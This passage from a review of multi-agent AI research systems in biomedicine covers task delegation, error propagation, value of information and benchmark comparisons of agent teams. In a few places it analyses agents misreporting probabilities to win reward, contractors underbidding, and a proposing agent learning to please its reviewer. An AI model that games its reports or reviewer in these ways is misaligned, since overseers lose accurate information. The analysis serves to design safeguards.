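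A bidder may also understate its costs because it expects to raise its price later. A laboratory that bid 10 can ask for 15 once it has the group's tissue samples and has produced half the images, because starting again elsewhere would be expensive. A bidder could also accept more work than it can do and complete only the most profitable jobs. In 1995 Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser extended the Contract Net so that contractors pay a penalty for backing out. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, suggest that contractors should put down a deposit before they start, and that an agent that defaults should cover any extra cost of replacing it.

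Suppose the laboratory earns 10 if the job succeeds and loses a deposit of 40 if it fails. Ignoring its running costs, it gains on average only if 10*q* is greater than 40(1 − *q*), so *q* must again be above 80 per cent. The deposit deters a laboratory that knows its chance is 60 per cent, but not one that mistakenly believes it is 90. Somebody also has to establish that the job has failed. A blurred image is obvious the same day, but a false claim about protein P might go undetected for years, and few contractors would leave a deposit that long.

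*Agora* (2026) describes an auction in which software calculates the bids for a group of language-model agents, so an agent can't win by quoting a low price. The software asks each agent how confident it is, calibrates the answer, and weighs it against the agent's price and speed. This takes one extra query for every pairing of a task with an eligible agent, or 45 queries for nine tasks and five eligible agents. The method suits a single organisation better than a market, because an outside company may not let its customer calculate its bids.

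### Markets between organisations

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect research agents from different organisations to pay one another for data, simulators and other resources. They suggest giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents could spend on computing power, datasets or priority in a queue. Under a test they borrow from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, the allocation would be fair if no user preferred another's share to their own. But they acknowledge that a more capable agent may bid more effectively with the same money. A group studying a rare disease could then lose microscope time to a group with an equal budget but a better agent.

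Tomašev and colleagues focus more on checking in their 2026 proposal. They want agents to delegate a task only if someone can verify the result, and otherwise to keep splitting it until someone can verify each part. For example, nobody could quickly verify an answer to "does P drive fibrosis?", but a group could verify that a laboratory had measured P in 40 named samples and returned the raw images. Each split adds negotiation and checking, so an agent should do small, low-risk tasks itself.

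Reputation is a cheaper safeguard, but an agent can build a good record by accepting only easy jobs. Long chains of contractors create another difficulty, because if the university hires a company that hires a laboratory, the university has no contract with the laboratory. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the company check the laboratory's work and the university check how well the company did so. They also expect competition to push agents into skipping expensive checks, so they want some checks made compulsory for high-stakes work.

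### How errors build up along a chain

Suppose a project has *n* steps, each of which goes wrong with probability *e*. A reviewer checks every step and catches and corrects a share *c* of the errors. A step then stays wrong only if the agent makes a mistake and the reviewer misses it, which has probability *e*(1 − *c*). The probability that the whole project is right is

(1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

The table uses an invented error rate of 5 per cent per step.

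| Review | Share of errors corrected | Whole right after 5 steps | Whole right after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 77% | 36% |
| Reviewer with independent errors | 0.8 | 95% | 82% |
| Reviewer with correlated errors | 0.4 | 86% | 54% |

The share of errors caught could fall from 0.8 to 0.4 if the reviewer shares the false beliefs behind half of the agent's errors, because it would miss all of those and catch 80 per cent of the rest. Under the formula, this overlap removes about half the benefit of having a reviewer over five steps. How much the errors of real models overlap has to be measured.

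Adding a second reviewer helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. If two reviewers each catch 80 per cent of errors independently, together they will miss 4 per cent, and the five-step project will be right 99 per cent of the time. If the second reviewer misses exactly the same errors as the first, the figure stays at 95 per cent.

The formula assumes that every step has the same error rate, that errors at different steps are independent, and that any uncorrected error spoils the result. It often underestimates how likely real projects are to succeed. A design agent may notice that the literature agent has confused mice with patients, and some mistakes don't affect the conclusion. Errors may also occur together. If one false belief caused all the errors, so that the five steps were either all wrong or all right, the project would succeed 95 per cent of the time without any review.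 Correlated errors across steps can therefore help a project, although correlated errors between an agent and its reviewer harm it.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer never damages sound work. Suppose it does so with probability *f*, for example by persuading an agent to change a correct analysis. Each step is then right with probability

(1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *ec*.

With *c* at 0.4 and *f* at only 0.02, the five-step project is right 78 per cent of the time, barely better than with no review. A reviewer that catches few errors improves results only if it raises almost no false alarms.

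The same arithmetic supports splitting tasks until somebody can verify them. Suppose a group splits its five steps into ten smaller ones, and its reviewer then corrects 80 per cent of errors instead of 40 per cent. Even if each small step goes wrong as often as a large one did, the chance that the whole project is right rises from 86 to 90 per cent. If the reviewer still corrected only 40 per cent of errors, splitting the steps would lower that chance to 74 per cent.

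### Which target to test

A group can spend its money on pursuing a target or on testing whether it is worth pursuing. The *value of information* is how much a test improves the expected result of the decision that follows, so even an accurate test has no value if it couldn't change that decision.

Suppose a true target is worth 100 and pursuing any target costs 20. An assay, or laboratory test, costs 2. It gives a positive result for 80 per cent of true targets (a sensitivity of 0.8) and a negative result for 90 per cent of false ones (a specificity of 0.9). If a target has a probability *p* of being true, pursuing it without a test is worth 100*p* − 20 on average, so the group should do so only if *p* is above 0.20.

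Protein P has a probability of 0.30, so pursuing it untested is worth 10. If the group runs the assay, it has a 0.24 chance of a true positive (0.30 × 0.8) and a 0.07 chance of a false positive (0.70 × 0.1). It pursues P only after a positive result, which gives an expected value of 0.24 × 100 − 0.31 × 20, or 17.8. Subtracting the assay's cost of 2 leaves 15.8, which is 5.8 more than pursuing P untested.

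| Target | Probability of being true | Value without assay | Probability after a positive result | Value with assay | Gain from assay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 | 10 | 0.77 | 15.8 | 5.8 |
| Q | 0.15 | 0 | 0.59 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| R | 0.05 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

P is the most valuable target, but Q is slightly more worth testing. The group would pursue P without the assay, so testing P helps only when a negative result stops them. The group would otherwise drop Q, so testing Q helps when a positive result shows that it is worth pursuing. A positive result would also justify pursuing R, but is too unlikely to make the test worthwhile.

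The difference of 0.1 between P and Q is too small to matter in practice. In general, the assay adds most, 9.2, to a target with a probability of 0.20, where the group can't decide between pursuing and dropping it. The gain falls to zero at probabilities of about 0.06 and 0.47. Below that range the group should drop the target, and above it the group should go ahead without the assay.

Hearsay-II's developers used quick tests in a similar way. One module applied a rough version of the grammar that took less than 1 per cent of the full version's processing time. It passed only the most promising word sequences to the full grammar, which corrected the rough version's mistakes.

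### Choosing a series of experiments

In a closed loop, finding the best complete sequence of experiments soon becomes impractical, because the number of possible outcomes multiplies with each added experiment. Researchers therefore use approximate methods.

*Bandit methods* take their name from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might be better. One standard rule gives each option the score

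average result + √(2 ln *t* / *m*),

where *m* is the number of times the gambler has tried that option and *t* is the total number of trials. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose a laboratory has tested 40 compounds from one chemical family, with 20 successes, and four from another, with one success. The first family scores 0.94 and the second 1.63, so the laboratory should test the second family next. If that family keeps failing, its bonus will shrink and the laboratory will return to the first.

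*Bayesian optimisation* suits problems with many related options, such as different doses or mixtures of ingredients. A statistical model fitted to the results so far predicts the outcome of each untried experiment and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The laboratory then runs the experiment with the best score. One common score is expected improvement, the average amount by which the new result would beat the best one so far.

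For example, suppose the best compound so far blocks 60 per cent of P's activity. The model predicts with certainty that compound A would block 62 per cent, and it gives compound B equal chances of blocking 35 or 75 per cent. A has the higher average, but its expected improvement is 2 points and B's is 7.5, so the laboratory should test B first. If all experiments cost the same and only the best result counts, expected improvement is the value of information from one more experiment.

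Both methods need someone to choose the options and a single measure of success, so they can't suggest a protein that nobody has put on the list. Their simplest versions also assume that each result arrives before the next choice. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, by Zitnik and colleagues, predicts that agents will have to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy results over days to months. A laboratory can choose experiments in batches instead, but it then can't use the result of one experiment to choose another in the same batch.

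### Values, delays and conflicting rewards

Most of the results in the earlier example depended on valuing a true target at 100. If the group or its funder sets the value at 400 instead, perhaps because patients have no other treatment, R becomes the best target to test, because the assay now adds 11.3 for R and 1.9 for Q. Testing P would waste 2, because the group would pursue it even after a negative result. Neither an experiment nor an agent that receives the value as an input can determine whether 100 or 400 is right, because that depends on how much people value a treatment for one group of patients compared with another.

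Delay also changes the answer. Suppose waiting for the assay lowers the value of a true target from 100 to 90, because patients get the treatment later or a competitor gets there first. The gain from testing P falls from 5.8 to 3.4, while the gain for Q falls only from 5.9 to 4.7. Delay matters more for P because the group could have started on it immediately.

The example also treated each target separately. If the group has the staff to pursue only one, pursuing Q after a positive result means giving up P. Testing Q then adds only about 3.9, while testing P still adds 5.8, so P becomes the better target to test. Shared instruments have a similar effect. An assay takes up microscope time that other work could have used, and an agent that sees only its own project can't calculate the value of that work.

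Agents may also have reasons to distort the numbers. Suppose the hypothesis agent is rewarded for every target the group pursues. It knows that R has a 5 per cent chance of being true but reports 50 per cent. This is above 0.47, so the assay no longer seems worth its cost, and the group pursues R immediately, losing 15 on average. A large enough exaggeration therefore leads the group to skip the test that would probably have exposed it.

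Credit for other roles can cause trouble in the same way. An agent that earns credit for keeping the microscope busy has an incentive to test R even at a loss. A reviewer that earns credit for each fault it reports will tend to raise false alarms, and one that earns credit for speed will miss more errors.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracing the value of a final result back along the chain and crediting each agent for what it contributed. This would give the agents a common interest in the outcome. But a drug project may take ten years to produce a final result, and an agent's contribution would be hard to separate from luck.

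The group could instead score the hypothesis agent's forecasts as assay results arrive. One method penalizes the agent by the square of the difference between its forecast and the outcome, counting a true target as 1 and a false one as 0. If the group eventually learns the truth about R, the expected penalty is 0.05 for a forecast of 0.05 and 0.25 for a forecast of 0.50. The agent does best by reporting what it believes, provided it has nothing else to gain. Arghal and colleagues note that such guarantees can fail when the forecaster has a stake in the decision. The group should therefore get its probabilities from an agent that gains nothing when a target goes ahead. It should also occasionally test a target that the agent rates as unlikely, since otherwise it would never find out whether those forecasts were too low. At the original prices, testing R would cost the group 0.7 on average.

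## Controlled comparisons of divided teams and single systems

An experiment testing whether dividing the work helps should give the team and the single agent the same model, tools and computing power, so that only the division differs. The comparison closest to this standard includes no biomedical tasks, and several of the biomedical comparisons test a complete team against a language model on its own.

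### Five structures on six kinds of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an *independent* team, several agents work alone and a program joins their answers without comparing them. A *centralised* team has a coordinator that also checks the agents' work. A *decentralised* team works by group discussion. A *hybrid* team has a coordinator but also lets its agents message one another. The researchers didn't test bidding or a shared record.

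They ran all five structures with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With six sets of tasks, this gave 260 combinations of model, structure and task set. For a given task, every combination used the same instructions and tools. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and how much better or worse two of the team structures did than the single agent.

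| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Searching the web | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% | −1% |

The 81 per cent gain in finance was a rise in success from 35 to 63 per cent of the tasks. Decentralised teams did nearly as well there and were the best structure for web search (+9 per cent) and office work (+6 per cent). Across all tasks and team structures, the average loss was 0.3 per cent.

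The transcripts help to explain why finance and Minecraft had such different results. A question about a company divides naturally, so one agent could read the news and regulations, another the company's official filings, and a third could examine its operations. A single agent had to do these one after another and covered each less thoroughly. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything necessary. The two kinds of task score almost the same on the researchers' 0-to-1 scale of complexity (0.41 and 0.42), so complexity alone doesn't explain the difference.

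The comparison was fair in most respects, but probably not in computing power. Kim and colleagues describe the budgets as equal and gave teams and single agents the same limit on total rounds of reasoning, but a single agent could finish well before reaching it. Single agents took 7.2 turns on average, against 27.7 for centralised teams, and solved about three times as many tasks per thousand tokens. Since both solved almost the same share of tasks overall, the teams must have used far more tokens.

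The teams' extra computation makes their losses more convincing, but some of their gain in finance may have come from that computation rather than from the division of work. The software and typed-command tests used only 20 tasks per combination, so any one of those success rates could be off by about 20 percentage points.

### How errors grew

The study's best-known figures concern errors. Relative to a single agent, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures are easy to misread, because they estimate from the transcripts how much extra work came from errors and failed coordination. They don't count wrong answers. The share of tasks that each structure failed varied much less:

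| Structure | Error amplification in transcripts | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 54% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 55% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 52% |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63% |

An independent team therefore failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, not 17 times. Error amplification no longer helped predict success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

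The kinds of mistakes also varied with the structure. The rate at which single agents omitted an earlier fact they needed was 16 to 25 per cent. Adding a coordinator cut this to 8 per cent and also reduced contradictions. Independent teams made both kinds of mistakes about as often as single agents, since no agent compared their answers. Hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at 12 per cent compared with 2 per cent for centralised teams.

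This is roughly what the formula for errors in a chain of steps predicts, because a coordinator can catch a mistake before the next agent uses it. But centralised teams failed as often as single agents, probably because the added work of splitting up tasks and passing messages cancelled out the benefit of checking.

### A self-organising team on biomedical tasks

Gao and colleagues ran a closer biomedical test with AutoScientists, their team of nine agents with no coordinator. The agents discuss which directions look promising and form smaller teams around them. Three of the agents, the analysts, then propose experiments for the rest to run. In each experiment, an agent changes a prediction program, trains it and checks whether its score improves. If a team runs about ten experiments without an improvement, the agents reopen the discussion and may regroup.

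The main comparison was with Autoresearch, a single agent that repeatedly changes and tests a program. Both systems used the same Claude model and had the same computing power for experiments. They attempted the 24 tasks of BioML-Bench, which ranks each result against human submissions to public leaderboards. A score of 74 means that the result beat about 74 per cent of those submissions.

| Area | Tasks | Single agent | Team |
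|---|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery | 9 | 46 | 65 |
| Biomedical imaging | 4 | 40 | 46 |
| Single-cell biology | 5 | 86 | 88 |
| Protein engineering | 6 | 97 | 97 |
| All | 24 | 66 | 74 |

Drug discovery accounts for more than four-fifths of the overall gain. Most of the tasks had only one run, so chance could have affected these figures a good deal. In one drug discovery task, the agents predicted which compounds block hERG, a channel in heart cells whose blockage can cause dangerous heart rhythms. The team scored 0.867, 0.830 and 0.862 in three runs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.867 ranks at the 86th percentile, but 0.843 ranks only at the 43rd.

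Another of their experiments is more convincing because the team and the single agent each had three runs. Both started from Kermut, an existing program that predicts the effects of mutations, and tried to improve its predictions for one protein. The team's programs ranked the mutations more accurately, with an average correlation of 0.838 against 0.809, and its worst run beat the single agent's best. All three team runs also found a useful way to rescale the measurements, and none of the single agent's runs did.

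The team used more tokens than the single agent in these comparisons. For a laboratory, the number of experiments may still be the right budget, since an assay usually costs far more than the tokens used to choose it. But the comparisons didn't test whether the single agent would have done as well if it had used the same number of tokens to criticise its own proposals.

### What a planner, a reviewer and a shared record add

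An *ablation* removes one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. Gao and colleagues ran four ablations on three biomedical tasks and on training a small language model. Higher scores are better on the biomedical tasks. The last column shows how many bits the language model uses to encode each byte of text, so lower is better.

| Version | hERG blocking | Signals between cells | Binding to blood proteins | Language model |
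|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full team | 0.867 | 0.924 | 0.873 | 0.9777 |
| No separate analysts | 0.738 | 0.858 | 0.813 | 0.9817 |
| No comments on others' work | 0.819 | 0.908 | 0.714 | 0.9814 |
| Fixed teams | 0.807 | 0.628 | 0.811 | 0.9833 |
| No comments and no shared record | 0.853 | 0.435 | 0.784 | 0.9833 |

The full team did best in every column, but each figure comes from a single run. The evidence for a separate planner is the most consistent. When the agents that ran the experiments also had to propose them, results fell on all four tasks, and fell sharply on hERG. But this version also had six agents instead of nine, so part of the loss may have come from the smaller team.

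The agents' comments are the closest equivalent to a reviewer agent's work. Removing them lowered performance a lot on the blood protein task but very little on the task about signals between cells. The agents also used comments to tell other teams about experiments that nearly succeeded, so this ablation measures more than the effect of criticism.

Removing both the comments and the shared record made the result on cell signals much worse than removing the comments alone, and the result on the language model slightly worse. But the scores for hERG and blood proteins went up, so it is hard to conclude that a record generally helps. On hERG, the version with neither comments nor a record scored 0.853, the same as the full team's average over its three runs, so there is no good evidence that communication helped on that task.

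The researchers also tried to isolate the benefit of regrouping during a project. A team that started with the same groups as the full system but couldn't change them reached 0.9794 on the language model, compared with the full system's 0.9777. The researchers take this difference as a sign that regrouping helps. But one of the full system's repeat runs ended at 0.9795, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

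The team also has an automatic check against lucky results, which matters because every later experiment builds on the best program so far. The team accepts a new program immediately if it beats the current best by more than 2*σ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation across repeated runs of the same program. If the improvement is smaller, an agent reruns the program from a different random starting point, and the team accepts it only if both runs beat the current best. None of the four ablations removed this check, so its contribution is unknown.

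### How many agents to use

More agents didn't reliably help. Gao and colleagues tried teams of 2, 4, 9 and 14 on three tasks:

| Task | 2 agents | 4 agents | 9 agents | 14 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hERG blocking | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.867 | 0.843 |
| Effects of mutations, with no starting program | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.670 | 0.506 |
| Language model (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9778 | 0.9777 | 0.9821 |

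On the mutation task, a team of two agents did best, and a team of fourteen did worse than the single agent, which scored 0.593. On the language model, two agents matched nine, although nine could finish sooner if they worked in parallel. Testing only the nine-agent version could have led someone to overestimate or underestimate the benefit of dividing the work.

Communication is one likely reason why large teams struggle. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula for the total number of turns *T* taken by a team of *n* agents:

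*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724.

It gives about 24 turns for three agents and 69 for six, nearly three times as many. With a fixed budget, each agent in the larger team has less left for its own part of the task. They concluded that this becomes a serious problem beyond three or four agents, though in one of their tests the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash kept improving with up to seven agents.

*Efficiency* can also mean different things. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. But total token use kept rising as the team grew, so eight agents still used more than four, and tokens per agent doesn't measure the quality of the work.

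### Complete systems against bare models

Several teams of AI agents for biomedical research have reportedly outperformed general-purpose models by large margins, but the tests didn't isolate the effect of dividing the work. ProtoPilot is a team that turns a biologist's request into a written protocol and then into code for a laboratory robot. A coordinator divides the protocol into parts, a specially trained agent writes each part, and the coordinator checks it before accepting it. A coding agent then translates the protocol into code, using a library of practical rules that originally came from experts.

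*A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested ProtoPilot on 294 tasks based on 98 existing protocols. To pass, the code had to be valid, match the protocol's quantities and clear the robot software's checks. ProtoPilot's code passed 96.6 per cent of the time, compared with 64.6 per cent for the best specialised rival and 35.0 per cent for the best general model. Three laboratory scientists also ranked protocols from seven systems without knowing which system had written them. On average, they put ProtoPilot first for 71 per cent of 34 requests, but one of them did so for only 38 per cent.

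These differences are large enough to matter to a laboratory, but they don't measure the value of a team, because ProtoPilot also had special training, the library of rules and internal checks for many of the faults counted in the test. A fairer comparison would be with one strong model that had the same library and the same chance to correct its code. The gap almost disappeared on ProtocolQA2, a set of questions about laboratory protocols where some of the other models could use tools: ProtoPilot scored 63.2 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro with tools 62.0, and Claude Opus 4.6 with tools 59.0. Jiang and colleagues didn't test versions of ProtoPilot without the coordinator, the checks or the memory. Laboratory robots successfully carried out several of ProtoPilot's plans, but there was no plan from a single model to compare them with.

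The Medical AI Scientist has a similar problem. It designs and tests AI methods for medicine, such as programs that classify scans, and its agents reason about each idea from the viewpoints of a clinician and an engineer. In *Towards a Medical AI Scientist*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built 171 test cases from 57 published papers, using each paper in three ways. When the system had to develop an idea from given papers, a language model rated the novelty of its ideas at 4.07 out of 5, compared with 3.00 for GPT-5 and 3.12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human experts also preferred its ideas.

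All the systems had the same task description, papers and data, but the divided team could also search for further evidence and refine its ideas over several rounds. When Wu and colleagues measured how completely each system turned its plans into code, the team only tied with GPT-5 Pro on open-ended problems. This suggests that one strong model could already do much of that work.

The BioAgents system Deep Research has agents for planning, literature, data analysis and checking whether a finding is new, and they share a summary of everything found so far. But in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested only the data analysis agent. It answered 48.8 per cent of open questions correctly on BixBench, a set of problems in computational biology, and 64.4 per cent in a multiple-choice version. These scores are 14 to 26 percentage points above earlier systems,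 though the researchers simplified the multiple-choice procedure. They are evidence that this one agent is well designed, but they don't measure what the planner or the shared summary adds.

HypoForge makes the reviewer's job more exact. One agent proposes a batch of hypotheses, and a second scores them on seven criteria. Three are pass or fail: whether the hypothesis could be proved false, whether it fits accepted theory, and whether data could test it. Failing any of these makes the whole score zero. The other four (grounding in evidence, causal plausibility, clarity and novelty) receive marks between 0 and 1, and the score is their geometric mean, so high marks can't easily make up for one serious weakness. For example, a hypothesis with three marks of 0.9 and 0.1 for novelty scores 0.52, although its ordinary average is 0.70.

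The system then writes down general lessons from the scores and gives them to the proposing agent for its next attempt. *HypoForge* (Qian, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system outperforms other research systems and versions of itself with different learned lessons. This is better evidence for learning from feedback than for using several agents, since a single model could also read the lessons. The proposing agent also learns to satisfy the reviewing agent, so higher scores may partly reflect skill at meeting that reviewer's preferences. The paper's design for testing hypotheses avoids much of this problem because the agents learn by comparing their conclusions with known results.

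### Teams against their best member

A team should also have to beat its best member, since researchers could use that agent alone. Voting can fail this test even when every member is fairly good. Suppose three agents judge whether protein P causes fibrosis, and they are right 80, 60 and 60 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right only 74 per cent of the time, less often than the strongest agent alone, because the two weaker agents sometimes outvote it.

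Kim and colleagues saw something similar when they mixed strong and weak models in 13 teams that searched the web. Centralised mixed teams did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams of only the strong model. Decentralised mixed teams did 2 points better, but the researchers attribute most of that gain to the stronger model. In one exception, strong Claude models did better under a weak coordinator (42 per cent) than under a strong one (32 per cent). For all three developers' models, strong workers helped more than a strong coordinator. Gao and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which teams did worse than their best member on some tasks.

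This complicates the case for giving a reviewer agent a different model, because a weaker model may lead the other agents to abandon correct answers. The danger is much smaller when the group can test the answers. If a program could check the three agents' answers, the group could try all three and keep one that worked. At least one would be right about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the vote. With an easy and reliable check, a team can therefore benefit from its weaker members' correct answers without relying on their judgment.

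### Which parts of a project to divide

In the fibrosis project, the early search for evidence on proteins P, Q and R resembles the finance tasks. Three agents could each take one protein, and none would need to know much about the others' reading until the end. Work on computational models is also a good candidate for dividing among agents if the group can score the models automatically. AutoScientists did well under those conditions because its agents could try many directions and find out fairly quickly which ones worked.

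Analyzing a single experiment is more like crafting in Minecraft, because each step depends on earlier ones. The choice of samples to exclude affects how to adjust the remaining measurements, and both choices affect which statistical test is suitable. One agent that remembers all these decisions will probably do better than three that pass summaries to one another. A separate reviewer could still check the finished analysis, because this adds only one hand-off, after the decisions have been made.

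The effect of tools is harder to assess. Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to lose more efficiency on tasks with many tools, apparently because agents had too little of the budget left to use them well. But the pattern was no longer statistically reliable once they allowed for having only six sets of tasks, and decentralised teams gained slightly on office work, which had the most tools. Kim and colleagues also gave every structure the same tools rather than giving specialists different ones. A team in which one agent knows the microscope's software and another the patient database might do better, and ProtoPilot's results with robot code make this plausible.

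Drexler's argument for specialisation has held up better for tasks with independent parts than as a general rule. Dividing a tightly connected task for safety is likely to reduce performance, at least with the kinds of team that researchers have tested.

### Whether stronger models shrink the gain

As single agents improve, they leave fewer failures for a team to fix, but coordination still takes effort. Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. This rule correctly predicted 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in the software and typed-command tests. But centralised teams did much worse than single agents on typed commands, where single agents averaged only 34 per cent, and decentralised teams did better on office work, where single agents averaged 63 per cent. The statistical effect behind the threshold also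 became uncertain after the researchers allowed for the small number of task sets. The threshold is a useful rule of thumb, but a group shouldn't rely on it alone to choose a structure.

The attempt to predict success from a team's features also had limited results. The full statistical model explained about 37 per cent of the variation in new combinations, while a simple model using only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36 per cent. Detailed measurements of how the agents coordinated therefore added little, although the full model could usually identify the best structure for the kinds of task included in the data used to fit it.

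Decentralised teams performed best at a smaller size with Gemini 2.5 Pro than with the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is some more direct evidence that stronger models need fewer agents. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the benefits of teams shrank as models improved, and strong single models often beat teams. Developers have since released much stronger models than any in these tests, so the 2025 gain in finance is probably a poor guide to how much a team would add now.

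AutoScientists used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, and its results suggest that as models improve, the advantage of a team may shift to harder tasks before it disappears. The team had no advantage in protein engineering, where the single agent already ranked at the 97th percentile. For the language model task, Gao and colleagues started both sides from a program that the team had already improved over 50 experiments. The single agent tried 100 changes and found no improvement. The team accepted seven changes in 93 experiments, though one was only a new measurement of the starting program. The first real improvement was a change that the single agent had never tried. However, each side had only one run. Each experiment also took just five minutes and gave a clear score, whereas an experiment on lung tissue might take weeks and could still leave it unclear what to try next.

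## Case reports of AI teams that plan and analyse research

The developers of the best-known AI research teams have mostly given their systems a real scientific problem and described the results. These case reports are closer than benchmarks to the research Drexler had in mind, because most of the questions were open and people tested some of the answers in a wet lab.

Much of this evidence comes from five AI teams. The Virtual Lab, from Stanford University and the research institute Biohub, designed small proteins that bind to the virus behind COVID-19. Google's Co-Scientist proposes and ranks hypotheses. Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, looks for new uses for existing drugs. Its successor, Kosmos, analyses datasets that scientists supply. Kosmos belongs to Edison Scientific, a commercial spin-out of FutureHouse (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025). The Virtual Biotech, also from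 Stanford, assesses drug targets and studies past clinical trials.

| System | Roles | What assigns the work | What passes between roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Lab | Principal investigator, specialists, critic | The principal investigator | Discussion in meetings |
| Co-Scientist | Six kinds of specialist | A supervisor | Hypotheses, reviews and ratings |
| Robin | Two literature agents, an analysis agent, a judge | A nearly fixed sequence | Written reports and test results |
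| Kosmos | Literature agents, analysis agents | A program that reads the shared record | Summaries in the shared record |
| Virtual Biotech | Chief scientific officer, specialists, reviewer | The chief scientific officer | Questions and findings |

### How the teams divide the work

The Virtual Lab imitates a university research group. The preprint that introduced it, *The Virtual Lab*, describes a principal investigator agent that coordinates a critic and specialists such as a chemist and a computer scientist. In a team meeting, all the agents discuss an agenda, and in an individual meeting, one agent carries out one task. James Zou, one of the two senior scientists on the project, told the precision medicine conference PMWC that a meeting might take less than a minute and that the agents typically run five meetings in parallel.

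Co-Scientist, which Google first described in February 2025, has a supervisor and more narrowly defined roles. A generation agent proposes hypotheses from the literature, a reflection agent reviews them, and a ranking agent compares them in a tournament. A proximity agent groups similar ideas, and an evolution agent combines or rewrites the strongest ones. A meta-review agent summarises recurring faults, and the other agents receive that summary in their instructions. The work ends with a hypothesis, and *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a rival system, points out that Co-Scientist neither performs experiments nor analyses them.

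Robin (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the cycle, starting with only the name of a disease. Crow, an agent that writes short literature summaries, answers questions about the disease's causes, and Robin lists ten possible mechanisms with a laboratory test for each. Robin then chooses one test and proposes 30 drugs to try in it. Falcon, a second literature agent, writes a longer report on each drug. People run the experiment, the agent Finch analyses the data, and Robin uses the analysis to propose more drugs.

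Robin began as an agent that could choose its own steps. Its developers noticed that it almost always called its tools in the same order, so they rewrote the coordinator as an ordinary program with a fixed sequence of steps and kept the specialists as agents.

Robin's agents share little of what they learn. Kosmos addresses this with a shared record called a *structured world model*. In each cycle, Kosmos starts up to ten tasks, each for a copy of the literature agent or the analysis agent. It adds summaries of their results to the record, then uses the record to propose the next tasks. An average run used 166 analysis agents and 36 literature agents, which wrote 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. Every statement in the final report cites either a paper or the code behind it, so Kosmos also keeps much of a provenance record.

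*The Virtual Biotech* (Zhang, Eckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI team organised like a drug company instead of a laboratory. A chief scientific officer agent receives a question, delegates parts of it to specialists in areas such as genetics, chemistry and clinical data, and combines their findings. The specialists are grouped into divisions, and a reviewer checks the work.

For its largest project, the team analysed 55,984 clinical trials, and more than 37,000 "clinical-trialist" agents recorded outcomes and linked each drug's target to biological data. There were fewer agents than trials, so either some agents handled several trials or nearly 19,000 trials didn't need one. Either way, the agents were copies of one narrow role, and few would have needed to exchange information. Kim and colleagues' teams did well on finance tasks that divided up in the same way.

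Like the Virtual Biotech, *Biomni* attributes slow progress to fragmentation, since each analysis needs different data, software and expertise, but it takes the opposite approach to design. The Virtual Biotech has one specialist for each area. Biomni is a single general agent that picks from a large collection of biomedical tools and databases as it works, so it doesn't have to pass findings to another agent. It also has no separate critic.

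### Tournaments and the division of effort

Robin and Co-Scientist both produce more ideas than a laboratory could test, and both choose between them with a tournament. A language model compares two proposals at a time and picks a winner. Robin then fits the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each proposal a strength *s* and assumes that proposal *i* beats proposal *j* with probability

*s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

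A drug with a strength of 3 should therefore beat a drug with a strength of 1 in 75 per cent of comparisons. The model can also rank two drugs that were never compared directly, using their results against the same other drugs. Robin needs this when it has more than 25 proposals, because it then compares only 300 pairs, drawn at random. Thirty drugs, for example, would make 435 pairs. With 25 proposals or fewer, it compares every pair, which takes at most 300 comparisons.

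Co-Scientist uses Elo ratings, familiar from chess. If two hypotheses have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400)).

This is the same model in other units, with *s* = 10^(*R*/400), and a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 76 per cent of the time. But Co-Scientist updates the ratings as it works, so it also uses them to allocate computing effort. Highly rated hypotheses get longer debates, and the evolution agent builds on them.

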